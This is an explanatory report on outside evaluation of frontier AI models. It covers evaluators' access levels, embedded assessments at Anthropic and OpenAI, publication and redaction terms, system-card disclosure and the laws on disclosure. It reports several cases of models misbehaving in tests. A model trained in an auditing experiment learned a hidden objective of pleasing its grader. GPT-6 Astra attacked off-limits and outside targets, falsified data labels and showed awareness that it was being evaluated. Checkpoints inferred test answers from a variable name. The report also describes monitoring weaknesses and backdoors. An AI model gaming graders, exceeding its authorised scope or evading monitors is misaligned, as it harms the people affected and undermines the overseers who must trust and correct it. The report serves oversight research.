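A developer can give outside evaluators full access to a model but bar them from publishing. Their work may then help the company fix its problems while the public learns nothing. A developer can also let evaluators publish freely but limit them to a chat window, which may leave them with little to report.

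### Three levels of access to a model

The EU's code of practice calls for companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what counts as appropriate. In their January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to make such promises more specific. Each level adds to the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use |
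|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts, answers and raw reasoning, for checkpoints and for versions without refusal training or filters | The model's standing instructions and tools, risky topics in its training data, a description of its safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Further training on the evaluators' own data, log-probabilities, scores from the safety filters | How the developer ran its own tests, and the settings it uses in deployment | Significant jumps in capability |
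| AL3 | The model's internal workings, and the filters themselves | The make-up of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

At AL1, evaluators can find obvious dangers and some jailbreaks. The model's raw reasoning helps them distinguish tasks it can't do from those it refuses or does badly on purpose. But they can test only a tiny share of all possible prompts, so their results depend heavily on which ones they think to try. Charnock and colleagues note that such methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger.

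AL2 lets evaluators train the model on a dangerous task, which can bring out abilities that prompts don't reach. It also lets them measure rare behaviour more cheaply. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

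If a dangerous answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.05, the model will give that answer on average once in 10,000 attempts. Evaluators who can only read answers need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Evaluators with log-probabilities (the logarithms of these numbers) can calculate the rate from a single pass through the model. This only works for an answer that somebody can write down beforehand, so it helps much less with a long task in which a model could misbehave in many ways.

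At AL3, evaluators can read the model's activations (the numbers the network computes while it processes a text) and change them to see the effects. They might look for an internal pattern that occurs when the model lies. On models with public weights, researchers have used such methods to uncover harmful behaviour that prompting missed. No outside evaluator had tried these methods on a closed model when Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper.

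Deeper access also gives a careless or dishonest evaluator more to leak. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and notes on how to get past its filters would help criminals. Charnock and colleagues think companies can control most of this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and having evaluators work through an interface. They consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers today.

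Information about a model can save evaluators time, but it doesn't replace access to the model. Even evaluators who had the full training data would struggle to find a backdoor by prompting alone. Information is also much less useful when evaluators have only a few days to read it.

### An experiment with a planted objective

Measuring what access adds is hard when nobody knows whether a model has a hidden problem, so in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately gave a model one. They used invented documents to teach the model that the graders used in training have odd preferences, such as liking recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these preferences. It also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of pleasing the grader.

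Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included looking at the model's internal workings, provoking it with unusual prompts and searching the training data. The fourth team, which could only send prompts and read answers, did not find the objective.

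The result fits the case for deeper access, but it comes from only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The three successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so the experiment can't show how much each helped. The data may have made the task unusually easy, because it contained documents describing the preferences that the model exploited. There might be no such documents for a real hidden objective. The teams also knew that they were playing an auditing game, so they had more reason to keep looking than evaluators have when a model may well be fine.

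### METR's reviews and the right to publish

METR's work in 2026 shows how much publication terms can vary, even for one evaluator.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examines whether AI agents have the means, motive and opportunity to intentionally cause harm inside the company that uses them. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. All four also answered the same detailed questionnaire, which METR designed.

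METR wrote a private report for each company. Participants could then approve non-public evidence, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's announcement. Charnock and colleagues explain in their September 2026 paper on embedded assessments that participants had no power to approve the public report itself. METR also stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Such a statement helps readers judge whether the missing information would have changed the verdict. The report's main weakness is that much of the evidence on the companies' practices came from their own answers.

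The terms were tighter for METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text before publication. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint and a version without safeguards, both through an interface, along with raw reasoning, a guide to its agent software and updated answers to some of the earlier questions. This is roughly the model access of AL1.

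METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. OpenAI still had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

If a developer can block findings, a report of no hazards is less informative, even if the developer never blocks any. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain hazard is present. Suppose also that evaluators would find the hazard 80% of the time if it were present and would never raise a false alarm. A review that reports no hazard should then lower the reader's estimate to about 8%. If the developer would secretly remove half of such findings, the same review should lower the estimate only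 to about 20%.

Much of this loss disappears if evaluators can say that a redaction matters. Announcing the review before it starts also helps, because readers can then notice when no report appears.

METR has had more access when reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. For its March review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. For a later review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, read a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August report, on misalignment (20 October) and automated research (5 November).

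These reviews let someone outside the company check whether the redactions hide anything important. But a reviewer who starts from the developer's report mostly examines the argument the developer chose to make. OpenAI describes its outside testing as more open-ended, with teams using their own methods to assess a capability or risk. For GPT-5, the topics included long-range autonomy, scheming and cyberattacks. Evaluators who choose their own methods are more likely to find something the developer didn't expect, though they can still miss a danger outside their assigned topic.

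### Assessments inside the company

An embedded assessment gives outsiders access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually at its offices. Evaluators need this access for questions they can't answer by testing a copy of the model, such as whether the company's monitoring would detect an agent misbehaving while it works there. METR acknowledged in its GPT-5.6 Sol review that it couldn't determine from ordinary pre-release testing whether models were learning to evade OpenAI's monitoring.

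The first such assessment took place at Anthropic and was published in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring and securing its own agents. It was a one-off pilot, with only tentative plans for a follow-up.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. Both exercises found previously unknown weaknesses in how the companies monitored their own agents.

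OpenAI received a 61-page report on the second exercise. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. The findings describe the system as it was on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it during the exercise. When the summary came out, it was good evidence that outsiders can find such weaknesses, but a fairly poor guide to how well OpenAI's monitoring worked by then.

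In a separate review, METR and Redwood examined how OpenAI's agents had behaved in the Hugging Face attack. The review was planned to last two days on site. The evaluators had questions about how OpenAI had put together the data and asked for a more complete set of transcripts. OpenAI agreed to two more visits, which brought the total to six days.

The review still had serious limits. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The incident was also so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

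Being able to query the model is especially useful for working out why an agent acted as it did. Evaluators can see from a transcript what the agent did and what reasoning it wrote down, but several explanations may fit the same transcript. If they can also run the model, they can change one detail, such as removing the scorer or making the rules more explicit, and see whether it still does the same thing. Because the reviewers couldn't do this, their account of what the agents did deserves more confidence than their account of why.

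### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish when negotiating the details, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

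On 15 October, Anthropic announced three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to a Reuters story published by the broadcaster CNA. In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second, they get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. The third adds access comparable to an employee's.

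So far only METR has third-tier access. Six of its staff have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. SecureBio has first-tier access and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

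Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models remain off limits. Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. But it says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong reason.

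METR has promised that its report will describe the scope of its work and the limits on its access, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. That should let readers check whether the secrecy around architecture hindered the evaluation.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's agreements of 16 November give each evaluator a different assignment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

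Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Six of its researchers will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models could covertly work against the company and whether anyone would notice. They will publish two reports, which will include a list of questions they couldn't assess. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

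METR has more freedom than Transluce to choose its questions. OpenAI selected the training run, its largest reinforcement learning run to date. Within that run and the agreed limits, METR sets its own priorities and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI has also tentatively agreed to another test of its monitoring. ITPro describes Transluce's narrower task as finding gaps in the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after training.

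Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models during training. This may be the first outside test of something like AL3 on a closed model. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may be very useful to OpenAI, but its main purpose is not to inform the public about the risks.

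The publication terms differ mostly in how much evaluators can tell the public about what is missing.

| Arrangement | Does the developer have to approve the report? | What the developer can remove | What evaluators can say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | By law, conclusions that depend on non-public information | METR disclosed OpenAI's right to block them |
| OpenAI, METR and Redwood, July to August | Public report limited to a broad summary | Sensitive information | Nothing independently about the redactions |
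| OpenAI and Apollo | No, for independent conclusions | Confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion | How redactions affect the conclusions |
| Anthropic, first tier | Yes | Whatever it doesn't approve | Only what it approves |
| Anthropic, second tier | No | Passages it requires evaluators to redact | They can dispute redactions publicly |
| Anthropic, third tier | No | Narrow categories set in advance | They can dispute redactions publicly |

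Apollo's terms are clearly better than those of the summer review. If OpenAI removes the evidence for a conclusion, Apollo can at least tell readers that they now have only Apollo's word for it. Anthropic's third tier still looks stronger, mainly because METR's access is broader and depends less on agreed questions.

The largest difference may be in who can talk to whom. Apollo's researchers can speak with employees whom OpenAI has approved, and can suggest others. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the researchers establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

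The rule on confirmation can reasonably be defended, because an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and a report based on office gossip would be unfair to the company. The approved list is harder to defend. Evaluators especially need to meet employees who think a safety test was badly done, and those employees may not want to say so if management will hear about the conversation beforehand.

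### The dispute over OpenAI's promise

Altman promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, reports that many safety researchers think the agreements fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

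Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, replied that evaluators are getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It also pointed out that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list.

OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety. They said afterwards that they worried the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly.

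The NPR story includes OpenAI's defence of the access terms but not its reasons for the dismissals. The former employees' complaint is a reason to look closely at the terms, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI dismissed anyone for supporting outside evaluation.

Judging by the agreements' terms, the critics seem to be right that the evaluators don't get the access an employee has. Mowshowitz agrees, but he is also glad that OpenAI chose capable evaluators and gave them valuable questions without being forced to. OpenAI says the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, which six technology companies voluntarily signed in September. The agreements may well satisfy the Accord and still fall short of Altman's earlier promise.

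### Who decides when an assessment happens

In their September paper, Charnock and colleagues compare four ways to time an embedded assessment.

The simplest arrangement is to let the developer decide when to invite evaluators, as in METR's pilot at Anthropic. This makes it easy to try something new, but a company may be more willing to invite evaluators when it expects a good result. Periodic assessments, perhaps every three months, remove that choice. They also let evaluators return to check whether the company fixed the problems they found. But staff know the date in advance, so they can tidy up the documents first.

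An assessment can also follow an event, such as a jump in capability, a change in monitoring or a serious incident. This sends scarce evaluators where they are most likely to be useful. But often only the developer knows the event has happened, so evaluators depend on it to tell them. If the event is an incident, they may arrive after the harm is done.

Unannounced visits, which are routine in food hygiene and nuclear safeguards, come closest to showing how a company works on an ordinary day. They are awkward to arrange at an AI company, where visitors need vetting, managed devices and supervision. They also often miss short lapses. If a company neglects its monitoring for nine days in a 90-day period, one random one-day visit has a 10% chance of falling within the lapse, and four independent visits have a 34% chance of catching it at least once (1 − 0.9^4). Surprise visits are much more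 useful when evaluators can also read complete logs, because a single visit after the lapse may then be enough to find it.

Charnock and colleagues prefer that evaluators have a continuous presence, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators who are already on site don't need a new agreement after each incident, and they can see whether a fix lasts. Where this isn't possible, Charnock and colleagues recommend periodic assessments, with extra ones after important events. Amodei has promised ongoing access at Anthropic. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are longer than any of the earlier pilots, but they end on a set date.

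### Confidentiality, money and independence

Developers have secrets to protect, and evaluators can be attacked. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for accessing public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. Such cases are a good reason to have evaluators work at the developer's offices on the developer's computers, which gives them deeper access with less risk of a leak. They are a much weaker reason to control what evaluators conclude, because an evaluator can omit the details of a vulnerability and still report how serious it is.

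Protecting secrets can also make an assessment worse. METR's team at Anthropic works behind an information barrier, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see its work. This makes leaks less likely, but the team can't freely ask those colleagues to check its reasoning.

Few people can do this work, which is another constraint. Six METR employees working at Anthropic can't assess OpenAI's largest training run at the same time, and every evaluator who works inside a company has less time for ordinary tests before release. The shortage also makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators between companies' successive reviews and making them wait before they take a job with a developer they have assessed, much as some senior US bank examiners have to wait a year. But with rotation, reviews lose people who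 have learned how a company's systems work, and waiting periods make it harder to recruit evaluators. For now, disclosing conflicts is probably the most practical protection.

Payment from the companies being assessed is the most obvious threat to an evaluator's independence. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it doesn't need the companies' fees. Few smaller evaluators can count on that much funding. Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

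Evaluators that take no money from developers still depend on them for access to closed models before release, and a developer could respond to a harsh report by withholding its next model. The assessments that METR lists as having no company involvement are of DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download. Nothing suggests that depending on developers for access has changed METR's conclusions, but readers can't easily check, particularly when Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

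A legal duty to admit evaluators would weaken that pressure. Charnock and colleagues cite Illinois' SB 315, which calls for large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. Developers could no longer avoid scrutiny altogether, but they would still choose their auditors. Bank examiners are in a stronger position because they work for the regulator, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't replace them.

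## What developers publish about timing and scope

Most people who rely on a safety evaluation will never see the model's raw reasoning or meet the staff who tested it. They have to judge from the system card, and sometimes a risk report, how much to trust an evaluation that found no problems.

### What a reader needs to know

Eight items are enough to judge most evaluations.

1. Version: which checkpoint the testers had, and whether the public got the same one.
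2. Dates: when the tests ran, when staff began using the model, and when it came out.
3. Amount: the hours of testing, the number of runs, and the number of distinct situations.
4. Elicitation: which prompts, tools and further training the testers used.
5. Safeguards: whether they were on or off in each test, and how the scoring treated refusals.
6. Risks: which ones the developer considered, which it left out, and why.
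7. Contrary results: findings that point away from the developer's conclusion.
8. Changes: what the developer altered in the model, the safeguards or the tests afterwards.

Leaving out even one of these details can make a result almost impossible to interpret. For example, "no dangerous actions" could describe 30 runs or 30,000. By the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 10% with 30 runs, but only 0.01% with 30,000.

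### The GPT-6 Astra card, item by item

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, the day it began releasing the model. The card is a useful example because it is long and detailed and covers the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical threshold. In the table, "stated" means that OpenAI gives the information outright, "implied" means that a reader can partly work it out, and "absent" means that the card's main sections on Astra don't include it.

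| Item | Mark | What the card contains |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Stated for several outside tests, implied for most of OpenAI's own | Apollo had a "near-final, representative version"; most internal results are just for "Astra" |
| Dates of tests | Implied | OpenAI built two tests after training ended; another uses software flaws disclosed between June and August |
| Start of internal use | Absent | An account of the internal safeguards, without a starting date |
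| Amount of testing | Stated for some tests | Three days for Apollo; 54,218 simulated coding tasks |
| Elicitation | Stated, in most detail for hacking | Agent software, effort setting, up to 64 helper agents, no expert hints |
| Safeguards on or off | Stated for most tests | Scores with and without refusals counted as successes |
| Risks covered | Stated | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement, several kinds of misalignment |
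| Reasons for leaving risks out | Mostly absent | Nothing in the capability assessment on why it has no tests for persuasion or nuclear weapons |
| Contrary results | Stated | Some appear only in the body of the card |
| Changes to the model after testing | Implied | Labels such as "near-final" |
| Changes to the card and tests | Stated | A dated change log |

The missing numbers matter most where OpenAI reports a zero. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a tempting but off-limits target in the surrounding infrastructure. At the highest effort setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. The text should give the number of runs but doesn't, so readers have to estimate it from another result. Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases in this test, and a rate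 that low requires at least about 400 cases. If the zero comes from the same cases, Astra's true rate of attack under these conditions could still be as high as 0.75%.

Apollo's results are much easier to judge because the card gives the length of Apollo's test and the share of samples in which Astra wrote about being evaluated, which reached 50.6% at the highest effort setting. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in 20,000 further runs where the prompt explained the harm that bad data would do, so the rule of three puts the rate there below about 0.015%. Readers who saw only these results would probably have been far more impressed, but Apollo concluded from the test's length and how often Astra wrote about being evaluated that the low rates are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

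How developers score refusals can also change a verdict. On a set of 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose by 16 questions, to 90%. OpenAI published both figures and used the higher one, which is the cautious choice because a model may refuse questions it could answer correctly.

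The card is less helpful about what OpenAI left out. It does acknowledge that no published measurement covers how readily Astra contacts other agents working for the same user in the same session, although OpenAI had noticed this behaviour in internal testing. It has no similar explanation for persuasion, so readers have to look in the company's frameworks.

OpenAI's opening summary describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Less reassuring findings from UK AISI appear further down. UK AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated setting where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples, for example by trying to slip malicious code into a public software project. When the instructions more clearly ruled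 out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the setting was simulated, and UK AISI doesn't know how much this affected its actions.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these results, and its summary does include other bad news, such as a decline in how well monitors can follow Astra's reasoning. But the summary omits that an outside evaluator saw the model go out of bounds in 12% of samples. The main contrary results should appear next to the conclusion they bear on.

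The change log is probably the card's best feature. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. On 22 September it corrected health scores that had come from a misconfigured test, and added results from slightly revised alignment tests. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target 59.6% of the time in the revised version, up from 55.4%. The difference is small, but anyone comparing a new model's score with an old one needs to know which version of the test produced each.

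### Where other cards leave gaps

Some system cards can be understood only alongside an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases its risk finding partly on Anthropic's earlier assessment that Claude Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. Anthropic reasons that Opus 5 is no more capable overall and shows no new concerning alignment properties. This is a sensible way to save work, but the conclusion about Opus 5 could miss any hazard that the Fable 5 tests missed. Readers therefore need the version, dates and amount of testing for both models.

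A single model can also need separate results for different configurations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one underlying model in two configurations. Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A refusal rate measured on Fable is very little evidence of how Mythos behaves, so any safeguard result in such a card needs to name the configuration tested.

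Lists of covered risks can look complete when they aren't. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) opens by naming malicious use, loss of control, CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Unlike OpenAI's list, it includes manipulation. But the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, criticises xAI for having no data on automated AI research.

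A developer can also describe a change of scope misleadingly in its system card. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objects to how Anthropic presented a new threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The threshold used to cover models that could significantly help threat actors. It now covers models that could replace scarce human expertise, which he considers strictly harder to reach. Anthropic calls the change a revision in its policy but a clarification in its system card. If he is right that the new threshold is harder to reach, "revision" is the accurate word, because a model could stay below it with an ability that would have crossed the old one.

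### How much developers disclose overall

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on what they publish about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in December 2025. Companies tended to disclose that they had evaluated capabilities and risks, but they disclosed less of the detail a reader needs to judge those evaluations: the methods, the involvement of third parties, whether others could reproduce the results, and how much the test material overlapped with the training data.

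The fall in the average overstates how much companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, explains that the researchers made several indicators stricter. They also added companies with low scores, including DeepSeek at 32, Alibaba at 26 and xAI at 14. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, which suggests the new standard is demanding but possible to meet. The index covers many subjects besides safety, though, so a high total doesn't guarantee a good account of dangerous-capability tests.

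The Future of Life Institute gathered more recent evidence for its July 2026 index, collecting material up to 3 June and sending companies a survey. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies, and none scored above C+ for risk assessment. Five companies returned the survey: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai. Their answers include several facts about timing and scope that are hard to find elsewhere.

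One question was whether each company had released the same version of its latest flagship model that went through the final round of safety tests. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai answered yes. Google DeepMind replied that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing. It ticked the option for changes described in the documentation, but explained that the model's card summary hadn't mentioned them. Google added that its full safety reports, such as the one for Gemini 3.0 Pro, contain more detail. The changes may well have been harmless, but readers of the 3.1 Pro card couldn't tell that the tested and released versions differed.

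Another survey question was whether outside tests had finished before or after broad internal use. Only two companies answered it, OpenAI with "after" and the other with "before". OpenAI has since tightened its practice. It required Astra to pass alignment tests before internal use and began with a period of restricted access. However, these were OpenAI's own tests, and the card doesn't give their dates.

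Only two companies answered the question about the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator, and both chose "more than two weeks". That is useful but easy to misread, because it describes only the evaluator given the longest access. Apollo had three days with Astra a few months later. The shortest window among the tests that support a conclusion is usually more informative than the longest.

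The survey has the limits of self-reporting, and some answers concern models that have since been replaced. The four companies that didn't respond, xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, also received the four lowest overall scores from the experts.

### A reporting standard for biology and chemistry

In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations in system cards, starting with chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies and included a three-page template for developers to fill in.

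STREAM asks developers to explain, under six headings, which threat a test is relevant to, how they built and scored the test, how they elicited the model's abilities, how the model performed, how people or other baselines performed, and how they got from the results to a conclusion. The last heading is especially useful because a developer that has to state which result would have changed its mind can't as easily decide afterward that a high score doesn't matter.

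The biology section of Astra's card does quite well by these headings. For one test, OpenAI explains that scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves and made three troubleshooting questions from each. Twelve other experts provided a baseline, and OpenAI set its warning level at the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%. Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% with refusals counted as successes. The card also explains why OpenAI retired some tests. OpenAI dropped a protein-binding test partly because some earlier checkpoints had inferred the number of correct answers from a variable named "single_true".

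The reasoning behind the Critical threshold is harder to follow. OpenAI ran four tests of skills related to designing new pathogens, and Astra stayed below the warning level on all of them. On one, it scored 0.528 against a warning level of 0.600. OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical. But it calls the warning levels preliminary and doesn't explain how many a model would have to cross to change that conclusion. If a successor crosses two, readers won't know whether OpenAI decided how to treat that result before or after seeing it.

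STREAM doesn't assess the quality of a test. A developer could fill in every heading for a test that is far too easy or has little to do with real weapons, though readers who know the subject could then see those weaknesses. STREAM also fits benchmarks better than open-ended red-teaming, which may lack a fixed set of questions, a baseline and a score.

### Reports that arrive after the model

Google gave the public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its model card on 16 April, 22 days later. Google explained the delay by saying that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. Outside experts complained that the published card gave few details of the safety tests. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking an international safety pledge.

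Google's reasoning has some merit, since a trial release can reveal problems and a card written too early may describe a version that soon changes. But "experimental" described Google's plans for the model and did not change what the public could do with it. For three weeks, nobody outside Google could check whether the tests had covered a risk they were worried about, and a missed hazard might have caused harm in that time.

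Current practice at the largest companies is better. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI promised to publish details of its safety tests at launch, and it did so. Delays now tend to affect the supplementary reports. Anthropic published its separate report on sabotage risk for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February, five days after releasing the model, according to the change log in the model's *System Card* (2026). The delay was short, but the report contained the argument for why the risk was acceptable, which a sceptical reader would want first.

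A card published on release day can still come months after the developer began using the model internally. Publishing a full card before internal use would reveal unreleased products, so a confidential report to a regulator is a more realistic remedy.

### What the law requires

Disclosure law is moving in that direction, though it requires much less than the eight items. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, companies send most of the detail to the regulator. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require companies to publish some of it. The New York law, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's. The main duties in both laws apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with very large amounts of compute.

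| Instrument | What is due, and when | What its definition of risk leaves out | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A full model report to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the EU market; a public summary where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | Harms too limited to count as systemic | The report describes how the company uses the model to develop other models, but is due only when the model reaches the market |
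| California, SB 53 | A public report before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | Manipulation; cyberattacks that a person closely directs; harm spread over many incidents | Summaries of risk assessments go to the state's emergency office, normally every three months |
| New York, RAISE Act | Largely as in California, from 2027 | Largely as in California | Largely as in California |

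The EU code has the most demanding content requirements. A model report must justify the release decision, document the evaluations and include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from them. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one on time. The public summary needs only a high-level description of the results and safeguards, so the AI Office may be able to check all eight items, while ordinary readers can check two or three.

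The report California requires must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which third parties took part. It doesn't have to state the tested version, the dates, the number of runs or the elicitation method, so a company could comply with a page of general statements. The law also sets no minimum length for testing, whereas the EU code has its 20-day guideline.

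SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The definition covers expert-level help with CBRN weapons, a model that evades its developer's or user's control, and serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a skilled criminal used a model as an assistant and directed each stage of an attack on a power grid, the attack might fall outside the definition however much damage it did. Developers can test for such attacks, as OpenAI does, but the law wouldn't require them to report the results.

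If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025, it might have required Google to publish a report along with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The law applies when a developer makes a new model available for others to use, unless the main purpose of the access is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could argue that an "experimental" release falls under that exception. The argument would be weak for a model that millions of people could use for ordinary work, but stronger for a small trial.

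SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This should make reports more honest, but it could make them shorter, because a company might get any specific claim wrong. Companies would no longer benefit from being vague if the law listed what reports must include.

The yearly outside audits under Illinois' SB 315 begin in 2028. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether its published account matches its records. But a company that promised too little can pass the audit even if it left an important hazard out of scope.

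### What developers could publish safely

OpenAI gives good reasons for withholding parts of its work on Astra. The model found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, and naming the products before their makers had fixed the flaws would help attackers. OpenAI also keeps its detailed scenarios for biological attacks private, although it shared them with selected outside experts. It withholds its full internal report on safeguards because the report contains information that could help people get around them.

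Developers also have reasons to withhold details of their tests. If a developer publishes its questions, later models may learn the answers in training, and their scores will then mean less. Even a description of how a planted target works could help a future model recognise one. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some outside evaluators, including government bodies, also prefer to keep their full findings private.

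Developers have almost no security reason to withhold the timing of a test. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a team had three days, ran 500 samples or tested a checkpoint from before the last round of training. The same is true of whether safeguards were on, how the scoring treated refusals, and which broad categories of risk the developer didn't test. Developers can publish all of this and still keep test questions, exploit details and attack scenarios private.

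| Information | Main danger in publishing it | What a developer could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Version, dates, hours and runs | Competitors learn about its schedule | All of it, at release |
| Safeguards and scoring rules | Little, if it leaves out how the filters work | On or off for each test, and scores under each rule |
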